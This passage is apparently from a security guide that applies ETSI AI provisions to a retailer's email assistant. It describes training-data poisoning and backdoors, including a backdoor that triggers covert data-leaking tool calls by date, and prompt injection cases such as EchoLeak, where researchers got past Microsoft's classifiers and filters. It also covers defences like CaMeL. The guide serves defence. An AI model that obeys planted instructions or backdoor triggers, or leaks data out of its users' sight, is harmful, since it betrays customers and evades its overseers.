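| Attachment or image with hidden instructions | Deployment | Same as the first two rows, but staff may not see the text | Way to block unused types of input | Keep attachments off until someone has reviewed the risk | Customer service manager |
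| New model version from the developer | Design | Emails that used to fail start to work | Numbered versions and advance access | Repeat the security tests before switching | Lead engineer |
| Staff login that can edit the system prompt | Deployment | Insider or thief rewrites the refund rules | Second person has to approve each edit | Remove leavers' logins; review edits | IT manager |
| Developer's training data | Design | Secret phrase triggers a refund | Record of where the data came from | Same refund limits; staff check a sample of refunds | Purchasing manager |
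| Flood of very long emails | Deployment | Costs rise and customers wait | Maximum message length | Limits on volume and spending; staff take over the queue | Operations manager |

ETSI's guide recommends recording how likely each threat is and how severe its effects would be. The retailer can't copy somebody else's ranking, because the ratings depend on how the system is used. In one example, the guide rates indirect prompt injection High for a recruitment chatbot and Low for one that summarises internal documents.

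The first two rows start with the same kind of email, and the refund version is probably more common because it pays the attacker immediately. The data leak still ranks higher because the retailer cannot recall leaked data. NCSC and CISA also advise treating an AI security risk as critical if a compromise could leak sensitive or confidential information. The backdoor in the sixth row ranks low because it is less likely than a hostile email and the same refund limits contain the damage. If the retailer removed those limits, the refund and backdoor rows would both need new ranks.

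Some risk will remain after every control is in place. ETSI lets operators weigh the cost of controls against their own tolerance for risk, so they may accept a remaining risk if they do so deliberately. The owner in the last column looks after the controls, but the person who accepts the remaining risk needs the authority to pay for the loss or switch the assistant off, and ideally did not build it. An entry could read: "The model may contain a backdoor that the developer has not found. We accept this while the limit is £50 per refund. Finance director, 12 January. Review if the limit, the model or the developer changes."

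The finance director can accept a loss of the retailer's money, but a data leak would mostly hurt customers. NCSC and CISA expect a provider to tell users about risks it cannot remove, so that they know what they are accepting.

### Training the people who do it

The quality of the table depends on what its authors know, which is the practical reason for provision 5.1.1. The provision requires organisations to include AI content in their security training, keep it up to date and fit it to each person's role. All staff have to stay aware of current AI threats, and those who build systems need training in secure coding and design for AI.

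At the retailer, customer service staff should learn to recognise an email that seems to address the assistant instead of the company. Engineers should learn why they can't trust the model's output, and the finance director needs to understand the risks well enough to decide whether to accept them. Under ETSI's guide, large organisations should review their training material at least once a year. Smaller ones can log important developments, such as a new OWASP list, and discuss them in knowledge-sharing sessions. An assessor visiting this autumn could reasonably check that log for the list's August edition. Attendance sheets are weaker evidence, since people can attend a course and still not know what to report.

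### How the exercise fails

Assessors have had little official help in judging this. ETSI's guide doesn't cover how to verify conformity, and the separate specification for doing so was still in development in January 2026, according to a notice on Wired-Gov. But assessors can find the three most obvious failures in ordinary records.

The retailer does threat modelling only once. Its threat model is dated January, and there is no record of an update before someone turned on attachments in March. ETSI's standard contributes to this confusion because it defines threat modelling as something that happens during "design and development phases", even though provision 5.1.3-1.1 extends it to later changes of settings. The guide's examples of such changes include turning on user feedback, changing login settings and allowing plugins.

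The retailer should set a review date as well as reviewing the threats when a setting changes, because attackers' methods change too. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, which is now updated monthly. Some of that growth reflects better record-keeping, so it does not prove that the retailer is in more danger. ETSI recommends regular reviews but does not require them, and its guide suggests anything from continuous checks for high risks to annual ones for low risks.

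**The threat model covers the model but not the tools around it.** The diagram shows the model as a single box, and the listed threats are all about rude replies and wrong answers. An assessor can find this gap by asking for a list of every account and key the assistant holds, then checking whether each one is on the diagram. If the refund software is on the list but not on the diagram, nobody has considered the main way to lose money. MITRE notes that agents are attractive targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts.

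ETSI's guide has a good exercise for preventing this. The retailer lists every connection and permission it plans to give the assistant and asks a security specialist what harm they could do with the same access. The retailer should also ask what happens if the assistant uses its tools in the wrong order, for example by paying a refund before checking that the goods have come back.

**A risk has no owner.** This is harder to spot because the table can look finished, with a control in every row and "IT", "the business" or "the supplier" in the last column. An assessor can pick a row, ask to speak to the person responsible, and ask when they last checked that the control was working. At the retailer, the finance manager should be able to open the refund software and show the £50 limit. If the entry is "the supplier", the assessor may find that the retailer thought the supplier had set the limit,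 but the supplier didn't know it was supposed to. Provision 5.1.3-1 does not require a named owner, so the retailer has to add that column on its own initiative.

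## Checking data, models and suppliers

Two of the threats in the retailer's table originate with the developer, one in its training data and the other in the new model versions it sends. The retailer can't fix either, but the developer can check what it trains on, and the retailer can check what it buys. For example, the retailer can be almost certain that the file it received is the one the developer published. It is much harder to tell whether the model in that file has a backdoor, and no available test can rule one out.

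### How a few documents can plant a backdoor

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in its training data. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the model's weights to make the right answer slightly more likely. Suppose an attacker publishes a few hundred web pages on which a rare phrase always comes before the same kind of odd text. A model trained on those pages may learn to produce the odd text after the phrase. Because the phrase appears almost nowhere else, the rest of the data does little to weaken this association, and the model behaves normally for everyone who doesn't use the phrase.

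*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which for a large model means a huge number of documents. Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute, collaborated on the study.

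The researchers trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, each containing a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and gibberish. The attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. They repeated each run three times and also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes, which gave 72 models in all.

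One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models had trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text.

But gibberish is only a nuisance, and the study doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model approve refunds or leak customer records. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages when a developer turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

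Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful behaviour by poisoning the data for fine-tuning (extra training that adapts an existing model). The trigger made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. To do this, an attacker must be able to add examples to the fine-tuning data. The retailer would make that possible if it fine-tuned a model on old customer emails, because anyone can email it.

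### What the 2026 studies add

The attacker still has to get the documents into the training data, which Anthropic considers the main obstacle. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment on a public web page would end up there. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a web archive widely used for training, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived when software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those survived the filters that developers use to remove poor material:

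3.4% × 71.9% × 5.5% ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the training data. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting.

The strongest evidence on dangerous behaviour is from this month. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command on its user's computer. They poisoned 0.1% of the original training text, and the backdoor survived clean post-training. The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was text that can occur naturally in the agent's work, and on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string.

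Hu and colleagues' figures imply that these results took roughly 500,000 poisoned documents. An attacker relying on web comments would have to try hundreds of millions of pages to place that many. In a single training run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. So a dangerous backdoor can survive a developer's clean post-training, but nobody has shown that 250 documents are enough to plant one.

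The two 2026 studies had opposite results on model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor after post-training, while Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over a rival, found that larger models kept less. The results may differ because of the planted behaviour, the post-training or the range of model sizes, which in Graf and colleagues' study only went up to 1.3 billion parameters. Commercial models are much larger than any in these experiments, so a buyer shouldn't assume that a larger model is either safer or riskier.

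### Why a backdoor is hard to find after training

Trying many inputs and looking at the results rarely reveals a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger and could try millions of phrases without hitting it. Ordinary benchmarks don't help either. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability before post-training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

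The visible reply may not change even when the trigger is present. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent model trained to send data out through one extra tool call whenever the system date was in 2026. The user got the same answer with or without the extra call. A retailer testing such an agent in 2025 would have found nothing, and in 2026 it would have had to read the agent's tool calls as well as its replies to detect the leak.

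Anyone who has a model's weights can also scan it for backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that works because backdoored models tend to memorise the data that poisoned them. The scanner extracts fragments of this data from the model, then looks for any that affect the model's internal workings as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed malicious response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

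That is a good result, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one in five clean models would still pass 13 in a row about 5% of the time. Microsoft also reports that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it can't examine a model that runs only on the developer's servers.

Some detection methods may give only a clue that a model has a backdoor. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to a known trigger, but none of them activated the backdoor. An analyst would have had reason to suspect the model but could not have shown what it does. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) released about 800 backdoored models for testing whether a defender can recover an unknown trigger, which should make methods easier to compare.

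A developer who suspects a backdoor may be able to remove it without starting again. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites specialised training that made removal more effective in the models tested and did not require knowing the trigger. Ordinary safety training is not a dependable substitute.

### Model files that run code

A malicious model file is a cruder attack than a backdoor because it targets the computer that opens the file. These attacks usually use Pickle, a format for saving data in the Python programming language. A Pickle file can contain instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and Python follows them when it loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that steal passwords or install other software, and these run before anyone uses the model.

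Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, relay reports of more than 100 malicious models in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. A year later, malicious models exploiting the same weakness were still appearing there. These cases show that attackers use this route, but they don't establish how much harm it does, because Smith and Ingram don't report how many people loaded the models.

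In late 2022, an attacker uploaded a package called "torchtriton" to the public index that Python programmers use to install software. It had the same name as a component that test versions of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, normally fetched from PyTorch's own index. Because the public index took priority, the installation program installed the attacker's package, which collected usernames, network addresses and files from users' home directories and sent them out. The attack did not involve a model, so a company that checked only its model weights would have missed it.

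Safer formats leave out the instructions. A safetensors file, for example, holds only the numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so a program can load it without running any code from the file. Some risk remains because some models come with separate code that the user has to run, and the loading program may have bugs. Old files can also reintroduce old weaknesses. Smith and Ingram warn that Keras, another AI library, gained a safe mode after version 2.12 but will still use the older, vulnerable code for a file made with an earlier version.

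A safe file format does not protect against a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model's weights. The retailer should still insist on a safe format wherever one is available, scan the download for malware and open it first on an isolated machine. It should not record any of these steps as a check on the model's behaviour.

### What hashes, signatures and bills of materials prove

ETSI's provision 5.2.4-1.2 requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share, so that recipients can check their copies. But an attacker who takes over a download page may be able to replace both the file and its hash, so the recipient should get the hash from a separate source or ask for a digital signature.

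A signature links the file to a secret key that only the signer should hold. An AI bill of materials is a list of what went into a product, such as its models, datasets and software libraries. Neither is an inspection of the model:

| Record | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one from which somebody computed the hash | Who made the file, or whether it was safe to begin with |
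| Digital signature | Somebody with the signing key approved this exact file | That a thief wasn't using the key, or that the model has no backdoor |
| AI bill of materials | What the supplier declares is in the product | That the list is complete or true |
| Training-data record | Where and when the developer says it obtained the data | That the data was clean |

Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues (2026), in *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems*, warn that signing keys can leak and that people can forge bills of materials. They add that many models arrive with no integrity check because no signing standard is in wide use. A complete bill of materials can also help an attacker choose a target.

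Hashes and signatures also stop matching when someone changes a file for a good reason. For example, people often compress models by storing the numbers less precisely, so that the models run on cheaper hardware. A compressed copy has a new hash, and the original developer may never have seen it. Batzolis and colleagues note that a model can look harmless at full precision and behave differently after compression, so the retailer should check and test the copy it will run.

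The bill of materials is most useful after purchase. When somebody announces a flaw in a software library, the retailer can search its lists for that library instead of writing to every supplier and waiting for replies.

### Keeping track of data and models

That search works only if the lists are current. ETSI's provisions under 5.2.1 require developers, operators and data custodians to keep an inventory of their assets and how they connect, and to track, authenticate and secure each version. For the retailer, the inventory would cover the exact model version, the system prompt, the software that calls the model, the mailbox, the order database and the refund software. A single row marked "AI assistant" is too vague. An assessor can test the inventory by naming one library and checking whether staff can use the inventory to find every system that depends on it, without asking colleagues.

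Provision 5.2.1-4.1 requires data and inputs to be checked and sanitised (cleaned and validated). This requirement applies again whenever a model is revised in response to user feedback or continuous learning. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on past emails, it could first remove personal details, duplicates and invisible characters, and have staff read a sample. It could also leave out emails that staff had not answered, because a fraudster can send thousands of those.

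Filtering alone won't stop a determined attacker. If 250 poisoned documents are enough and the filter catches 90%, the attacker can plant 2,500 and still get 250 through. Hu and colleagues similarly conclude that a filter would need to catch nearly everything, and that poisoned documents can read like ordinary prose. The retailer might do better not to train on customers' emails until it has a good reason to.

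Under Provision 5.2.2-3, developers also have to build and tune models in dedicated environments with technical separation and least privilege. They may use non-public training data only in the training and development environments. This separation limits what a malicious file can reach and keeps training data, such as customers' emails, off the public-facing server. ETSI's definition of a developer includes a retailer that adapts a model. An assessor can check the data restriction by logging in to the live server and looking for training files.

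Developers also need to protect the records of public training data that they keep under provision 5.2.4-2, because an attacker may alter the records to disguise bad data. Even accurate records only help trace poisoning after somebody has discovered it, because an entry for a poisoned page looks like any other entry.

### Due diligence on a model and its supplier

ETSI requires a risk assessment and due diligence for any external component (5.1.2-4) and any external provider (5.1.2-7), and requires organisations to follow secure supply-chain processes (5.2.3-1). But the standard only recommends making sure that the provider itself follows the standard. It doesn't set out the checks either. For a bought-in or open model, a reasonable order is:

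1. Trace the origin. Find out who trained the model and who has changed it since, because a popular download may be somebody's modified copy. If the trail ends at an anonymous account, treat the origin as unknown.
2. Read the documentation. It should cover the sources of training data, intended uses, limits and known ways of failing. A thick folder can still say little about the data. Batzolis and colleagues compared three major governance frameworks and concluded that the evidence they call for is mostly about deployment, although the most consequential decisions come earlier.
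3. Check the file's integrity. Compare the hash, verify any signature, and record who did it and when. A published hash that nobody compared has protected nobody.
4. Check the licence and support. Confirm that the licence allows commercial use, and find out who will supply fixes and for how long. "The community" is not somebody the retailer can telephone.
5. Search for known vulnerabilities. Public databases mostly list flaws in software, such as one in LangChain, a tool for connecting language models to other programs, that let attackers run their own code. An empty result is useful for the software but reveals little about the weights.
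6. Examine the supplier's own security. Ask who can change the model, how the supplier protects its signing keys and where outsiders can report a flaw. Ask for evidence, such as an independent audit, since a supplier can tick "yes" on every line of a questionnaire.
7. Write an exit plan. Decide how the service would continue if the supplier closed, raised its prices or withdrew the model. A plan that names a replacement nobody has tried is only a guess.

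The retailer should also repeat evaluations itself, as ETSI requires for released models. If the model is open, the retailer may have to do more of this work alone, because ETSI accepts that some developer provisions are "less applicable" in that case.

### The retailer's choice between a hosted and a downloaded model

In this invented example, the retailer has two offers. It can pay a developer to run a model on the developer's servers, or download an open model and run it on its own. Neither offer settles the question of poisoned training data. The other checks come out differently:

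| Check | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Retailer relies on the developer's word for which version is running | Retailer can compare the hash itself |
| Backdoor scan | Only the developer can do it | Retailer can do it, but may miss some backdoors |
| Malicious file | Mainly the developer's problem | Retailer's problem from the first download |
| Customers' emails | Go to the developer | Can stay on the retailer's servers |
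| Security fixes | Developer maintains the model's servers | Retailer has to notice and install them |
| Unexpected changes | Developer may replace the model | Model stays the same until the retailer changes it |
| Supplier closes | Service stops | Service continues, without new versions |

The downloaded model gives the retailer more to check, which helps only if someone there can do the checking. The retailer's 300 or so emails a week hardly justify a specialised server and the staff to maintain it. A hosted model from a developer that publishes its test results and names its versions is probably the better choice. The contract then has to cover what the retailer cannot inspect, including what happens to the emails.

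The answer would change if the emails were more sensitive. A pharmacy might reasonably pay for its own server to keep questions about medicines in the building. It could also rent an open model from a cloud company to avoid maintaining the machine, but then it would have to check both the company that trained the model and the one that runs it.

Either business may still want a component that fails some of these checks. Suppose the retailer starts selling in Wales, and the only Welsh translation model good enough for customer emails is a volunteer's modified copy with no record of its training data. Provision 5.2.3-2 permits the retailer to use it but requires documentation that can justify the decision, a risk assessment and controls. Recording that the model had the best score wouldn't be enough, because a backdoored model can also score best. An adequate entry might read: "No documented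 model translates Welsh well enough. This one runs on a separate machine without internet access, and a Welsh speaker reads each translation before anyone acts on it. Customer service manager, 3 March. Review in six months, or when a documented model becomes available."

ETSI also requires the retailer to share this documentation in an accessible way with its end-users, including the customers who write in Welsh.

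## Designing the system so that a deceived model can do little harm

A model from a careful supplier, with a matching hash and full documentation, can still follow instructions in a stranger's email. The retailer therefore has to assume that a hostile email will eventually fool the model, and design the rest of the system so that the model can do little harm when that happens.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

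The retailer's model receives its system prompt and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the parts and train the model to give the system prompt more weight, but the model learns only a tendency, so a sentence in the email could still have at least as much effect as one in the system prompt.

Engineers have dealt with a similar problem in databases, which programs query using a language called SQL. If a careless program pastes a visitor's text into an SQL command, the visitor can insert a command of their own. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the text separately from the command, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025, explains why this remedy doesn't carry over to prompt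 injection.

A language model has no separate place for the visitor's text. The retailer can put markers around the email and tell the model to treat everything between them as data, but the markers and the instruction are tokens in the same sequence as the email. David C accepts that such techniques make attacks harder, but thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection.

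David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. He also repeats a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes someone's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. While the assistant reads Ms Shah's email, it should be able to do no more than she could do by logging in to the website.

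ETSI's provision 5.1.2-2 requires developers and operators to ensure that AI systems withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and system failure. Because the provision applies to systems, a system can withstand an attack that deceives its model if, for example, the refund software still blocks the payment. Probably nobody could conform if the provision required the model never to follow hostile text.

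### EchoLeak and the permissions that met

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse a flaw that researchers at Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. The flaw, which has the official number CVE-2025-32711, depended on three things being true at once:

- Anyone outside the company could send an email that Copilot might later read.
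- Copilot could read the same internal files and messages as the employee using it.
- The program that displayed Copilot's answers could fetch material from the web automatically, which gave information a way out.

Together, these let an outsider's email make Copilot collect confidential information and send it out. The employee only had to use Copilot as usual and didn't need to click on anything. Microsoft had a classifier to detect hostile text, a filter to remove outside links and a list of approved web addresses, but the researchers got past all three.

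Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers. EchoLeak is good evidence that this route existed in a widely used product, but not that anyone lost data through it.

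A similar flaw, ShadowLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. The research agent sent the outgoing request from the service's servers, so a company monitoring its own computers might have seen nothing. This flaw was also found by researchers, not through a known attack on the public, and was fixed in early August 2025.

ETSI's provision 5.1.2-6 requires granting only the permissions that a function needs. Following it might not have prevented EchoLeak, because each of Copilot's permissions could arguably have met that requirement on its own. An assistant that summarises an inbox has to read outside email, and one that answers questions about a project has to read the project's files. An assessment of permissions therefore has to cover what they allow in combination. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly notes that a valid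 credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take.

The retailer's assistant is more exposed than Copilot in one respect. It replies to the person who wrote the email, so an attacker doesn't need a hidden way to get the data out.

### Filters and training lower the odds

The easiest defence to add is a filter that scans each email for hostile instructions before the model reads it. But attackers can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and a stricter filter also blocks more emails from genuine customers. David C advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

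Training the model to resist has more to show for itself. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested five models in systems of several cooperating agents, with 949 cases of planted instructions per model. These are the results when the models had to rely on their own resistance:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% |
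| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% |

A retailer still needs other protections despite the result in the last row, partly because a real attacker can change the wording after each failure. Attackers who did this in a large public competition had some success against every leading model tested. Also, zero successes in 949 cases is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%. At that rate, a retailer that receives 20 hostile emails a month would see about one successful attack a year, and one that receives 2,000 would see about eight a month.

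A low attack success rate can also reflect a model's limited ability. Flash Lite completed only 27.8% of ordinary tasks in the same kind of system, so some attacks may have failed because the model couldn't carry them out.

The retailer should still use a filter and choose a resistant model, since both reduce how many attacks succeed, but neither limits the damage from a successful attack.

### Six patterns for limiting what hostile text can do

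Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the assumption that the model will sometimes be fooled. Once an agent has read untrusted text, they argue, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They doubt that general-purpose agents can meet this standard with current models, but think agents built for one job can. They propose six patterns:

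| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do | What the system loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Make it pick the wrong action | Requests that nobody anticipated |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the content of a planned action | Tasks where one result determines the next step |
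| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Distort the answer for their own document | Tasks that don't split up neatly |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another with no tools reads the untrusted text | Distort what the reading model returns | Tasks where the planner needs to see the text |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before any untrusted text arrives | Change the data the program handles | Steps the program didn't anticipate |
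| Context-minimization | The software deletes the user's words once the model has turned them into a request | Influence the request itself | Replies that pick up on what the user said |

The difference between choosing an action and filling in its content matters most in practice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant emailing today's schedule to the user's boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant fixes its plan before opening the calendar, so hostile text there can't add a second recipient. But the text can still rewrite the whole message, which the boss will receive from a trusted colleague.

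The paper applies the patterns to ten applications, including an email assistant and a furniture shop's chatbot. These are worked designs rather than experiments, so they show what each pattern rules out but don't measure how often a real system would fail its users. CaMeL is the best-studied example with such measurements.

### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL combines code-then-execute with the dual LLM pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023.

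Suppose a member of the retailer's staff types, "Email Ms Shah a summary of the courier's note about her parcel."

1. A privileged model reads the request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that finds the note, summarises it and emails the summary to Ms Shah.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the note and stores it under a name, so the privileged model never reads the contents.
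3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the note and returns a summary.
4. The interpreter labels the summary with where it came from and who may read it. These labels, called capabilities, carry over to anything made from the summary.
5. Before sending the email, the interpreter checks the labels against security policies that somebody wrote in advance. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

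If the courier's note contains a hidden instruction to email out the customer list, the quarantined model has no tools to carry it out, and the program has no step that sends the list. The hidden text can still make the summary false, so Ms Shah might read that her parcel is lost when it is in a depot. Steps 1 to 3 prevent hidden text from changing which actions the system takes, and steps 4 and 5 limit where the data can go.

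### What CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, gave every agent in their test systems its own CaMeL protection. The average attack success rate across the five models fell from 12.9% to 0.2%.

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from AssetOpsBench, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. This excludes 29 tasks that nobody could complete as written. The average drop for the two strongest models was 13.4 points, so the loss may keep shrinking as models improve, although it is still large. The tested systems used several agents, and a single assistant might lose more or less.

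In most of the lost tasks, the agent's next step depended on the result of an earlier one. If the courier's note says that the parcel needs a customs form, an ordinary agent can find the form, but CaMeL's program can do so only if the privileged model included that step when it wrote the program.

In other failures, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued as normal. Engineers also have to document exactly what each tool returns, because the privileged model has to write its program without seeing example output. Peters-Gill and colleagues consider this a modest, one-time job for each set of tools.

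### What the 2026 work corrects

The remaining 0.2% came from what Peters-Gill and colleagues call boundary laundering. In their demonstration, a user asked the system to summarise job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the database, a coordinating agent had the results summarised, and a third agent sent the message. All three used CaMeL.

The database contained a hostile instruction, which the first two agents correctly handled as untrusted data. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary containing that instruction into its request to the third agent, and CaMeL treats requests as trusted. The third agent's privileged model treated the instruction as part of the request and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

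The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. No attack succeeded against any of the five models. Performance fell by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, a drop small enough to be due to chance. These tests ran without the security policies in step 5, so they show how well the system protects the choice of actions, but not how well it controls where data goes.

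Other criticisms apply to CaMeL even when it runs a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues report two flaws that Garby and colleagues found. The interpreter can keep treating a value as trusted even when untrusted text determined how the program set it, and CaMeL's way of retrying failed programs can leak information. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it inherits the first flaw. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises CaMeL's policies as "temporally local", which suggests they are poorly suited to rules about the order of events, such as paying a refund only after the goods come back.

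These problems are fixable, and CaMeL still offers much firmer protection than a filter. But its guarantee covers the design, and the software a buyer gets may not fully implement that design.

### The Rule of Two and its critics

Most organisations won't build an interpreter, and many need a quick way to see whether a proposed agent is dangerous. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) says that, until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

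- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If the agent needs all three properties without starting a new session, it should not run autonomously, and at a minimum needs human approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant, which could give up one property by reading only messages from trusted senders (A), working without private data (B), or sending messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (C). The system targeted by EchoLeak had all three.

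The rule builds on the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, which Willison described in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). Willison covered Meta's version in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) and then objected to its diagram, which marked the combination of A and C as safe. An agent that reads hostile text (A) and can change things (C) may still do harm without seeing any private data.

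The retailer example shows why he is right. If the assistant couldn't open customer records but could still pay refunds, a fraudster could trick it into paying one. Meta could answer that refund software is a sensitive system, so the assistant has all three properties. The rule would then cover this case, but almost any tool worth attacking would count as both B and C, and two teams could classify the same agent differently.

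Meta says that the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it. The rule is a good first check at a design meeting. An agent with all three properties needs a redesign or a supervisor, and someone still needs to check what an agent with only two of them can do.

### Two designs for the retailer

The retailer's original assistant has all three properties, and it can't give up A because it is there to read strangers' emails. CaMeL doesn't fit neatly because it relies on a trusted user to make the request, but here the request is the untrusted text. The retailer's engineers can solve this by deciding the assistant's steps themselves before any email arrives.

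The **action-selector pattern** limits the model to a fixed list of actions. The model reads the email and returns a number from one to four: send a tracking link, send a link to the returns form, send the delivery policy, or pass the email to staff. The software ignores any other output and sends a standard reply. The model has no access to orders and writes nothing to customers, so a hostile email can at worst get its sender the wrong link.

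The drawback is that the system can be as frustrating as an automated phone line. For example, a customer who has already explained how a lamp arrived broken receives a link to a form asking for the same explanation.

**A separate reader.** This design adapts the dual LLM pattern and adds context-minimization. One model reads the email but has no tools. It can return only an order, chosen from the sender's own, and a reason, chosen from a list that includes "damaged", "late" and "wrong item". Ordinary software checks the order against the refund rules and pays any refund to the original card, within the limits already set. A second model then writes the reply from the order, the reason and the outcome, without seeing the email. The software sends the reply to the address on the customer's account, in case somebody has forged the sender's address.

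A customer can still lie about a broken lamp. But an attacker who uses hostile instructions can now get no more than they could by lying on the web form, which the retailer has to deal with anyway.

| | Original assistant | Fixed list of actions | Separate reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email asks for another customer's details | May send them | Sends a standard reply | Reply can draw only on the account holder's order |
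| Email demands a refund that isn't due | May pay, up to the limit | Pays nothing | Pays only if the order and stated reason meet the rules |
| Email tries to put words in the retailer's mouth | May succeed | Fails | Fails unless the email's text reaches the second model |
| Genuine customer has an unusual problem | Attempts an answer | Passes it to staff | Passes it to staff |

The separate reader can handle more of the tasks the retailer wanted done, but it costs more to build and its replies can seem cold. If the customer mentions that the lamp was a wedding present, that detail won't reach the second model. Someone will eventually suggest adding an "other details" field to make the replies friendlier, but that field would pass the email's own words to the second model, which is boundary laundering again. An assessor can check for this by asking for the list of fields that pass between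 the two models and looking for any that accept free text.

Before choosing, the retailer could ask staff to sort a month of old emails by hand and count how many each design would have handled. If the fixed list would have handled nearly all of them, the separate reader probably isn't worth building.

Either design also makes it easier to follow ETSI's provision 5.1.3-1.2 on superfluous functions. The reading model doesn't need to interpret images, browse the web or run code, so the retailer should turn those functions off or block access to them. The retailer should also send replies as plain text so that they can't load anything from the web when a customer opens them.

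### When a person has to approve

The retailer could instead keep the original assistant and have a clerk approve every refund. Suppose about 150 of the 300 weekly emails ask for refunds, and five of those are hostile. Checking all 150 at two minutes each takes five hours a week, and the clerk sees 29 genuine requests for every hostile one. After a few weeks of correctly clicking "approve", most people will start approving requests without reading them.

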